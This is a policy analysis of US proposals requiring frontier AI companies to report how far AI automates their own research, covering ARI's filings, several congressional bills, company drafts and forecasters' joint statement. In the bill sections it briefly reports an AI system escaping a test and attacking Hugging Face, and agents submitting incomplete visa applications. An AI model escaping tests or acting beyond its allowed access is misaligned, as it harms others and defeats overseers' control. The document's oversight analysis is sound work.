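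Urgent filings could also miss gradual change. The share of research that Claude led at Anthropic rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August 2026. The rise might not have looked material in any single week, so it might never have triggered an urgent filing. Quarterly reports would have caught it, though perhaps slowly. If the regulator copied the SEC's deadline of 40 days after the quarter ends, officials might not read about a change that happened on 1 April until 9 August.

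The rule could give earlier warning of a sudden change. If the four days had run from 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff got Claude Mythos Preview, the filing would have been due on 2 March, about four weeks before a summary might have gone to California. But Anthropic could have argued that it had nothing to file, because it concluded in April that the model had not brought a dramatic acceleration.

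The blueprint is also unclear about when the four days start. One passage counts them from the discovery of a material shift, and another from the change itself. Staff may take weeks to learn how much a new model helps them, so a deadline counted from the change could pass before anyone had noticed the change.

The 8-K itself offers a simpler solution, since it mainly lists specific events that companies must report. A company that changes its auditor has to report it without deciding whether investors care. A regulator could write a similar list for AI research, for example the first internal use of a model more capable than any before it, or a decision to let agents start large training runs without approval. The list would miss unexpected events, so it would still need a general clause about material changes, but fewer filings would depend on a company's judgment of what is important.

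A list could also cover weaker oversight. According to ARI's summary of the filings, an urgent report would contain measures of "material R&D automation gains" and any safety responses the change had triggered. A company that halved its review staff while its agents did the same work as before would have no automation gain to report, and officials might not learn of the cut until the next quarterly filing.

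### Secrecy and penalties

The filings would be confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests. The public would get summaries of only the safety, evaluation and oversight category, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to outsiders than the rest. It would also get a yearly government report combining the companies' figures. Like the industry totals that Chan and colleagues suggest, this report could hide a jump at one company, but the regulator would still see each company's numbers.

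Under the blueprint, developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep the required records. Companies that find and correct their own mistakes in good faith would not be penalized for them, and the blueprint includes a guarantee that "no developer is ever penalized for a truthful disclosure alone".

Because of the word "alone", an honest filing could still lead to stricter reporting, an examination, or a finding that the company had broken its own safety framework. For example, a framework might require extra safeguards once AI does half of the research without supervision. If the company truthfully reported 55% and had added no safeguards, officials could punish it for the missing safeguards, even though they learned of the breach from its filing. This seems fair, since otherwise a company could excuse any breach by reporting it. But it gives companies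 a reason to choose vague thresholds, which is why ARI also wants minimum standards for frameworks.

A company could avoid making a knowingly false statement by not checking whether its statements are true. ARI's insistence on logs and compute records makes this harder, because a company that keeps such records can hardly claim not to know what is in them.

### How far the securities comparison holds

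The comparison with securities filings works well for timing because both systems combine regular reports with urgent ones. In both, Congress requires the reports and a regulator works out the details.

The 10-Q is a weaker model for enforcement. Because 10-Qs are public, analysts can compare them with rivals' reports, journalists can look for odd figures, and shareholders can sue if they were misled. Most of an ARI filing would be visible only to the government, so the regulator's staff would have to do all of this work. The figures in a 10-Q also follow accounting rules that took decades to develop, and AI research has no such rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting in June on OpenAI's draft of a federal law, pointed out that metrics for recursive self-improvement do not yet exist. ARI's plan also lacks these metrics,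 although starting from compute narrows the gap.

Frontier developers also have little experience with such filings. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* explains that the JOBS Act of 2012 let companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise vast sums privately without filing the reports that listed companies do.

By October 2025, the Trump administration was pushing to move listed companies away from quarterly reports. Strauss and colleagues cite the view of Sarah Williamson of FCLT Global, an organisation that promotes long-term investing, that what a company discloses matters more than how often. She also thinks companies should treat more things as material. Her view on frequency is a good argument for putting more effort into the four-day filing than the quarterly one to manage immediate risks. It is a weaker argument when the aim is to measure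 research speedup, because tracking a trend requires regular readings, and two a year would be few while automation is growing this quickly.

### ARI's proposal of October 2026

ARI continued to press for a federal law after August. On 16 September, it joined groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute in writing to the Senate's leaders (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The letter called for government-set safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further. The signatories described these as the minimum they would expect. They did not include filings on automated research, which suggests that the filings are easier to give up in a negotiation than the rest of the blueprint.

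In October, ARI proposed a framework centred on regular federal filings. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (Defense One, 26 October) that it would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. The August filings had the same aim, but since then, on 4 October, President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and given it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. ARI's framework could therefore influence an administration plan due around 1 February 2027 as well as a bill in Congress.

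Clayton's first concern is incident reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes it as a central priority for the task force, which is considering making it compulsory. His example was a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Officials would learn from incident reports when an AI system had done something wrong, but not when a company's research had doubled in speed without anything going wrong. ARI's filings are meant to cover that second case.

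### The employees' letter and the Institute for Progress

The Institute for Progress report began as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and colleagues found that this request rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow it down is a good response. The signatories did not argue for any of these claims in detail, so Fist and colleagues examined each one.

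It found some empirical support for the first. In one open-ended AI safety project, for example, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% performance improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. In a simple forecasting model by METR, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The evidence was less clear on whether automation was already speeding up progress. Anthropic's tests suggested a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August. In November, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which supports Anthropic's result, although part of that evidence comes from unreleased models that Epoch AI could not test.

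Fist and colleagues thought the other two claims rested more on qualitative argument, but could not rule them out. They also found "pacing" too vague to act on and gave it a narrower meaning, in which officials and companies would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too risky and set thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and compute to safety research or to deploying existing AI more widely. Under this kind of pacing, progress could still be much faster than it is today.

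For information about automated research, the Institute for Progress report lists five categories:

- general AI capabilities and the science behind them, such as how much each stage of training contributes to progress;
- AI's skill at research tasks, from writing code to setting a team's direction;
- each company's own automation, including staff numbers, how often people review AI's work, how compute is divided, and how fast its models improve;
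- how companies manage the risks, and what incidents have occurred;
- the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave.

Fist and colleagues want Congress to require companies to disclose only the last two and to protect whistleblowers, and they think several pending bills already cover much of this. They want employees and industry bodies to persuade companies to publish the others.

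### Compulsory or voluntary figures

The two plans would therefore treat the same figures very differently.

| What a company could report | ARI: compulsory and mostly confidential | Institute for Progress: voluntary and mostly public |
|---|---|---|
| Internal capability level | No specific measure in the filings, though government examiners would test the models | Differences in test results between internal and public models |
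| Share of research work done by AI | Share of compute devoted to autonomous work, every quarter | Scale and difficulty of the tasks that companies give to AI |
| Research speedup | No direct measure | How fast each company's models improve, and why |
| List of systems running internally | Not specified | Not on the list |

The Institute for Progress list comes closer than ARI's to covering research speedup, because it includes each company's rate of improvement and a breakdown of the causes. An official with only ARI's figures would know that automation was growing, but would need something like METR's analysis of Anthropic to estimate how much it was speeding up research.

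Fist and colleagues do not argue separately against making their figures compulsory, but one of their criteria for any policy is that it should not create a regulator that others are likely to misuse. They also describe publication as a return to companies' earlier practice. In 2020, OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training, and in 2022 Google published how model performance depends on compute and data. But those papers came out before ChatGPT turned language models into a large business, and the companies stopped publishing such details for commercial reasons that have since grown stronger.

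Events since August support both sides. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily published figures within weeks, which shows that some companies will share such data without being required to. But they chose different measures, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. A confidential filing would have suited the redacted material better, because other developers would not have seen it.

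The voluntary approach also fits poorly with the report's idea of pacing. One of its illustrative thresholds is a rate of improvement from one model to the next. Officials could not tell whether a company had crossed such a threshold if the company could withhold that rate.

The Institute for Progress proposes placing CAISI staff inside frontier companies, where they could learn about major research projects and internal deployments directly. It wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and has previously suggested a staff of 184. ARI similarly wants a standing team of examiners like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. Anthropic would be among the companies with officials on site, and its co-founder Jack Clark, who writes Import AI, welcomed the Institute for Progress proposals, comparing them to extra pedals and sensors for a vehicle that might one day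 need to slow down.

ARI leaves open whether the Commerce Department or several agencies would run its system. Any agency receiving the filings would need staff who could tell when a company's share of autonomous compute had risen only because the company had changed how it counted experiments. CAISI has such expertise, but ARI would ask it or another agency to do for AI research what the SEC does for company finances with the help of thousands of outside analysts.

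## Bills in Congress and the developers' own drafts

Congress would have to pass a law to make ARI's quarterly filings compulsory. By early December 2026, members had introduced several bills on frontier AI, but only one was mainly about AI systems doing AI research. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced that bill, the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), at the end of August. It would add a condition to CAISI's existing voluntary testing.

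### Disclosure as a condition of testing

CAISI, which is part of NIST, tests models before release under memorandums of understanding, which are written agreements that a developer is free to decline. The bill would forbid NIST's director from signing such an agreement unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI in the research and development behind the model under test. The text gives three examples of what the director could request:

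- any measure of this use that the developer keeps in the ordinary course of business;
- an estimate of how much of the use had no human review;
- the method behind that estimate.

The test would also have to cover the model's ability to do AI research autonomously, and NIST would have to track trends in that ability on an ongoing basis.

The method behind each answer may be the most useful of these items. Nobody can compare Anthropic's automation index with OpenAI's count of agent workdays. Under the bill, the director could have asked both companies the same question and how each had reached its answer. If AI wrote 1,000 changes to the training code at each of two companies, and an engineer at each read 50 of them before approving the batch, one company might report 950 unreviewed changes and the other none. An official who knew their methods could see that both had reviewed the changes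 in the same way.

The director would decide which systems count as "frontier", so a developer could not avoid being asked by keeping its training compute below a fixed threshold. The three items are only examples, so the director could also ask for a breakdown of compute. But every request must concern the model under test. Officials could not use the bill to ask about research on other models or for a list of the systems a company runs internally.

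### A developer that signs no agreement

A developer that signed no agreement would have no obligations under the bill, which restricts the agreements NIST may sign but doesn't penalize a company that signs none. The condition might even reduce what officials learn, because a company unwilling to discuss its automation could withdraw from testing altogether, and CAISI would then lose its results on weapons and hacking too.

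The bill applies to testing before deployment, so it would rarely cover a model that a company never meant to release. It would also seem to leave any agreements already in force unchanged until the parties replaced them.

In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides's office argues that the government has no reliable way to track how fast companies' internal capabilities are growing, or to notice a sudden leap. Its example is an AI system that broke out of a test in July and attacked another company, an incident no federal agency could foresee. The bill would probably not have helped agencies foresee it. Officials might have learned how the developer built the system, but not that the developer was about to run a risky test.

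Harrigan's office stressed that testing would stay voluntary, with no new mandates for companies, according to MeriTalk. This design would spare Congress from having to agree on a threshold, a regulator or a penalty, and the condition would reach several leading developers quickly because they already work with CAISI. A company that stopped testing to avoid one question would draw attention to its answer. But the design works only while companies think testing is worthwhile, and the developer with the largest speedup to hide would have the strongest reason to stop.

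### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose mandatory duties on AI developers and create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive their reports. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with two more members from each party.

The bill defines a frontier developer as the state laws do, using a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has also taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because a developer must meet both financial conditions, a laboratory that spent $3 billion on models for its own research and earned almost nothing would be exempt from the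 duties on internal use. Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to change the law to cover those developers.

A large developer would have to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether to use a model internally. At least every three months, or on another schedule that the Commerce Department accepts, it would have to send the department a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

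Most of this comes from the state laws, but the federal wording is stricter. California's duty covers only the assessments a company happens to make, whereas the bill's phrase "a summary of an assessment" seems to require an assessment each time. Officials would have to review the reports they receive, which no state requires for these summaries. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a summary 90 days late could cost a company $90 million.

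The bill would also require developers to report more incidents, including theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face might have qualified as a loss of control under the bill, though the bill does not define the term.

Very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to examine their safety practices, including those for internal use, and the verifier would report to Commerce at least every six months. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

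That summary lists no duty to report on automated research. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, so a company whose research had doubled in speed would not have to report it. Commerce could prescribe a format for the quarterly summaries, but it would struggle to justify requiring speedup figures in a document about mass casualties and billion-dollar losses.

Trahan has since tried to fill this gap. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her revised version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. She published a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month, so the public could not tell whether companies would have to report the share of research done by AI, the speedup, or only their own account of their progress.

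### Two Senate bills

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a broader disclosure duty in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to give the Department of Energy detailed information about an advanced AI system, including its data, weights and architecture, before deploying it. The department would study dangers such as loss of control and, within 360 days, recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress.

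MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill but points out that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. MIRI is a research institute that regards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as a threat to everyone, but its objection also applies to less extreme dangers. A company could use a model in its own research for a year without telling the department about it. When the company wanted to release the model, officials would receive far more than under the FRONTIER Act, including access to the weights, which would let them test the model themselves. They might also learn how much AI had contributed to building it, because the information would cover how the developer made the system, but by then it would be too late to manage the risks of internal use.

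The newer Senate measure comes from Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford. According to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), they planned to introduce it on 24 September, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce its disclosure requirements on certain AI companies. The FTC mainly works on consumer protection and competition, so it would be a natural enforcer for what companies tell their customers, but it has less experience than CAISI with the confidential technical data that reports on internal research would contain.

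### When the Congress ends

None of these bills appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill has been with the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July, and there is no sign that the hearing took place.

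The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Members can introduce the same text in the new Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee. The discussions, drafts and alliances carry over. Whitesides co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a group of more than two dozen House members from both parties that plans to help write AI bills.

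Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That gives Trahan's version a better chance of a hearing, but her party still needs Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Obernolte had not accepted her changes by 1 December, so the strongest provisions on automated research may lose the bill the Republican support it needs.

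### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most detailed published figures on automated research, each proposed their own federal system in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June, treats recursive self-improvement as potentially the most important safety issue of the coming decade. Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days later. In the autumn, Anthropic gave members of Congress a private draft bill based on the framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the bill.

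| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework and draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure on automated research | Measurements of recursive self-improvement go to CAISI; a public report explains how the company tracks it | No such duty in Baker Botts' summary |
| Checks on internal use | Outside assessors examine highly capable internal deployments and report to CAISI | Outside evaluators regularly review each developer and its models, and report imminent dangers to Commerce within 72 hours |
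| Incident reports | Incidents involving deployed models | Major safety incidents, to Commerce |
| Power to stop a model | None; CAISI tests models before release and recommends changes | Commerce can ask a federal judge to halt a model's release or use |
| State laws | Congress overrides those on the same frontier risks | Congress overrides some of those on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incidents |

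OpenAI's draft would give a government tracking research speedup more of the information it needs. Developers would share their measurements with CAISI, and outside assessors would periodically check them using methods CAISI developed. But the draft's duty to report incidents covers "deployed models". If "deployed" means what it does in California's law, a developer would not have to report an internal model escaping a test, as happened at Hugging Face a month later.

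Anthropic's coverage rule suits internal use better than the FRONTIER Act's. According to Baker Botts, it would cover any developer of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. It would therefore apply to a laboratory that spends billions on research but has no customers, which the FRONTIER Act would miss. As Baker Botts describes it, though, the draft would not require companies to report the kind of figures that Anthropic published voluntarily in September and suggested that others publish. A registered evaluator might ask for them, but the summary includes no requirement to do so.

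The companies also differ on what the government may do with the information. OpenAI would let a developer release a model against CAISI's advice if it published the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline for testing the model, the developer could release it without penalty. Anthropic would let the government stop a model, but only if there was a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to go through a judge in Washington, and every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend the model. This would protect companies from abrupt orders, but officials would need strong evidence to go to court over an internal model, and only the developer and its evaluators would have that evidence.

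### The critique of OpenAI's measurements

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint clause by clause. Its main objection is that the hardest duties depend on methods that do not exist, including a way to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI would have CAISI create these methods with the AI companies, which would also supply the data. IST thinks this would give the companies more lasting influence than the wording of the law would, because whoever chooses the measure largely decides what counts as dangerous.

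Such choices can greatly change the result. ARI's proposed measure, the autonomous share of compute, can be tiny or very large depending on whether AI-designed experiments count. A developer advising CAISI would have good reason to argue for leaving those experiments out. CAISI could still learn from developers' expertise, but IST wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and make the final decision itself.

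The objection is less serious for figures that don't depend on a theory of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI already records how long its agents run and how much inference its researchers use, and it could send CAISI those numbers now. A law could require such figures from the start and better measures later. But IST is right that officials could not set a legal limit on self-improvement, or say which of two companies was closer to it, until they had a common measure.

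It also questions whether private assessors are the best choice. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff might be able to assess them directly, sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest than an industry of assessors paid by the developers. If CAISI misses a testing deadline, IST suggests giving it a limited extension. Under OpenAI's version, a new model would face the least scrutiny when CAISI was busiest.

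### Preemption as the price

Both companies want Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety, meaning that federal law would override them. The Great American AI Act, the June draft from which Obernolte and Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act, would have gone further by preempting state laws on AI model development in general for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act's clause covers a narrower subject, barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. A state could still argue that a duty already in force is not "new".

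Supporters of preemption argue that companies need one rule for the whole country. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state requirements are especially costly for small businesses. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and most of it comes from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

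This argument is weak for reports on internal use, whatever its merits for AI law in general. Small businesses do not have to file the reports, and the three states' provisions are so similar that a large developer could send almost the same document to each. A better reason for a federal system is that no state can match the federal government's classified intelligence and weapons experts. Even Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who opposes broad preemption, told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

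State lawmakers have strongly opposed the wider versions. In June, Fiefia and 202 others from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican in the House, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

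IST's warning about timing applies to any version. If Congress overrides the state laws before the federal system works, nobody will receive reports until it does. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days to set up its reporting channel. If the states' duties ended on the day the President signed the bill, companies could go half a year without sending anyone a summary of internal risks. In that time, a developer could start using a new generation of models in its research. Congress could easily avoid this gap by keeping the state duties in force until the first federal reports arrived.

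Trahan's November revision would replace the clause with "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it protected people more than the federal one. New York could then keep its power to write further reporting rules and use it to ask for figures on automated research if Congress did not. But someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. A state law requiring incident reports within 15 days is plainly weaker than a federal rule of 72 hours, but it is much less clear how to compare a yearly state audit with a federal verifier's report every six months.

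### The administration's voluntary measures

President Trump has so far relied on agreements with the companies. His Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued at the beginning of June 2026, sets up what IST describes as voluntary preclearance, in which developers can submit models for government review before releasing them. Like a testing agreement with CAISI, preclearance requires the developer's consent and applies only when a release is near. The reporting rule that Trump revoked in 2025 was mandatory and also covered models that companies did not release.

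On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. An outside auditor could examine internal use of a model months before its release, earlier than a review timed to the release. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that gave its auditor little access, or left automated research out of the audit, would not break the law.

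## The joint statement by forecasters of slow and fast change

Besides party politics, a federal reporting law faces disagreement among experts about whether AI will ever speed up AI research enough to need one. On 12 November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which people from both sides set out where they agree. They expect very different futures, but they all want governments to watch for rapid progress inside AI companies.

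### Two essays and a workshop

Each side had published an essay in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. Two weeks later, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy.

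In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on automated AI research. Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent it looking for a near-term question on which they strongly disagreed, but to their surprise found none. Carlini then brought the wider group together and wrote a first draft of the statement, which the others rewrote until it represented their views.

### What happens once AI does AI research

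Both sides define "strong AGI" as AI systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people at virtually everything people do. They agree that until such systems exist, automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so research will speed up, "but not dramatically so".

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems can do all of AI research. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033.

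Narayanan and Kapoor think that limits outside the laboratory would hold back progress, and they give self-driving cars as one example. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned games such as chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would also have to learn from the real world, so a company could not build it just by automating its own research.

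Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of the CSET workshop, describe four ways automation could go:

- Explosion: AI does more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next, until research goes 10, 100 and then 1,000 times faster than it would with people alone.
- Fizzle: AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep driving improvement, and progress levels off early.
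- Amdahl's law: work that AI cannot do, such as devising whole research programmes, limits the overall pace.
- Expanding pie: people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

*AI 2027* describes something close to the explosion scenario. Toner and colleagues adapted their diagrams of Amdahl's law and the expanding pie from a post by Kapoor.

The same figure for AI's share of research work could fit several different speedups. Suppose a research project used to take 100 hours of people's work, and AI now does 90 of those hours instantly. If nothing else changes, 10 hours remain and the project goes ten times as fast. If the project now also needs 60 hours of new work that only people can do, 70 hours remain and it goes about 1.4 times as fast. A company that measured AI's share against its old list of tasks would report 90% in both cases.

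### The three agreements on reporting

Three of the eleven points in the joint statement concern reporting. In one, on transparency and auditing, both sides think developers should have to be open about their safety measures and should publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe. They also want independent auditors to evaluate systems during and at the end of training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

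Another is that governments need enough technical expertise to track how AI capabilities advance and how they spread through the economy. The last is that rapid capability gains made in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, whether or not they led to superintelligence. To prevent this, the group wants four kinds of information to leave the companies:

- the latest trends in AI capabilities;
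- the guidelines and constraints that companies try to instil in their models;
- the techniques they use to align and control the models;
- related safety incidents and evaluation results.

The group says this information should flow "quickly out of the companies and to the public", not only to officials.

The forecasters did not ask companies to report what share of their research AI does or how much AI speeds it up. A trend in capabilities could show that progress had accelerated, but not whether AI was the cause.

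### Why both sides want to know

Kokotajlo's group reasons that if full automation of AI research brings a sudden acceleration, the outside world will have little time to react, and even less if the company keeps the acceleration secret.

Narayanan and Kapoor's support is more surprising, because they argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, not development. On that view, the speed of research inside a company matters much less. But they also want policies that stay useful if their assumptions turn out wrong, and they call transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk.

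In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not expect recursive self-improvement (RSI) to lead to superintelligence. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved". They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong rather than slightly wrong. For them, evidence of RSI would therefore be a warning that they may need to rethink their policy advice as a whole.

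### An earlier proposal by Kokotajlo and Ball

Kokotajlo had already found common ground with another opponent. He and Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI developers as whole companies, had disagreed about California's SB 1047. A few weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed it, they proposed four measures in Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024):

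- Developers would tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, as measured by their own safety plans, but not how they achieved it.
- They would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- They would publish their safety cases, including those for internal models, with sensitive details removed. Regulators would not have to approve them.
- Whistleblowers would get protections based on those in SB 1047.

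Disclosure of new capabilities is most relevant to internal use because it would apply as soon as a developer noticed a capability, whether or not it planned a release. The developer could remain anonymous by disclosing through the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI.

Under this proposal, developers would also not have to report the share of research done by AI or the speedup. A developer would give notice of automated research only if its safety plan treated this as a major capability and it decided that a model had reached it. When METR thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own threshold, the public would have heard nothing under this proposal unless Anthropic agreed. A single notice would also not show whether the speedup later rose from twofold to fourfold.

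In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026, Ball gives a further reason why outsiders might miss an acceleration. AI already improves faster than most people can follow, so they might not notice if it began improving much faster. He compares the public to someone at the roadside who sees one car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300, and to whom both just look extremely fast.

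### What each side should expect the figures to show

A reader of the joint statement asked in a comment what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The statement does not identify any. The table is an inference from the two sides' arguments, and neither side has endorsed it.

| Reported figure | Fast change (Kokotajlo's group) | Slow change (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Would count against fast change | Would count against slow change |
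|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal models' test scores | Close to the maximum on most current tests | The same | Nothing | Nothing |
| Share of research done by AI | Keeps rising, eventually including the choice of what to research | Rises for well-defined tasks, while people move to new ones | The share stalls for two years while models keep improving | AI takes over the choice of what to research, and people find no new work to do |
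| Research speedup | Modest at first, then steep as AI approaches full automation | Rises gradually, then levels off | AI does nearly all the research, but the speedup stays at two or three | The speedup doubles several times in two years |
| Gap between internal and public models | Widens | Stays at a few months | Shrinks as AI does more research | Internal models improve rapidly at work outside AI research without new real-world data |

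Test scores cannot show which view is right, because both sides thought AI systems might match or beat the best people on all the main current tests by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests are weak evidence of whether AI can do the underlying job.

Even the other figures may resolve less of the disagreement than Americans for Responsible Innovation hopes. A twofold speedup in 2028, with people still directing the research, would fit both views, because Kokotajlo's group does not expect steep acceleration until around 2030 or later. Rapid acceleration in the next two years would be much more informative than its absence. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework predicts slow effects on society even if capabilities advance quickly, so they could accept a large speedup as evidence against their forecast for AI research without giving up their main thesis.

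Toner and colleagues found the same difficulty at the CSET workshop. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic concludes that it lacks general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress blames poor software that developers will soon fix. New data may not resolve the dispute, because each side can explain why a result that contradicts its view is temporary. It would help if both sides wrote down in advance which results would change their minds.

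The evidence so far shows how hard this can be. Commenting on the second part of Ball's essay, a member of the AI Futures Project estimated in February 2026 that AI was speeding up research by less than 50%. METR found in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but the two estimates came from different methods and METR's was imprecise, so the difference may not reflect a rapid rise. Ball had counted a doubling in the rate of improvement among the less dramatic outcomes of automated research.

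The group said in November 2025 that it was still working on metrics to tell the two futures apart before they arrive, but it appears to have published no joint set by early December 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor have also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a system that warns when agents cross thresholds for large real-world effects. Such tests could show what agents can do, but a government would still need the companies' own data to learn how much research the agents do.

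### Where the agreement runs out

Safety measures are the only thing the joint statement says developers "should be required" to disclose. The statement does not say whether a law should force companies to publish their capability trends. Ball and Kokotajlo said that the measures they proposed could be either laws or voluntary commitments.

People at the CSET workshop generally supported more transparency but disagreed about making it compulsory. Some with government experience said AI companies were willing to share information with agencies informally. A strict legal duty could make companies more cautious by giving their lawyers more say over what they share, and fixed requirements could become outdated. These are real drawbacks, especially for an agency on good terms with developers. But Toner and colleagues also note that companies now release patchy information and may choose it to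 attract investors. Officials could keep the informal channels and require companies to report only a few basic figures.

Ball is more sceptical of regulation than Kokotajlo. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he opposes safety standards for frontier developers for now because he doubts that officials could design good ones. He still wants private bodies to check whether developers follow their own safety plans and to report to the public and the government. Firmer opponents of compulsory reporting, such as Mehra at the Mercatus Center, objected mainly to its cost and legal basis. Those objections would apply even if everyone agreed about the pace of AI.

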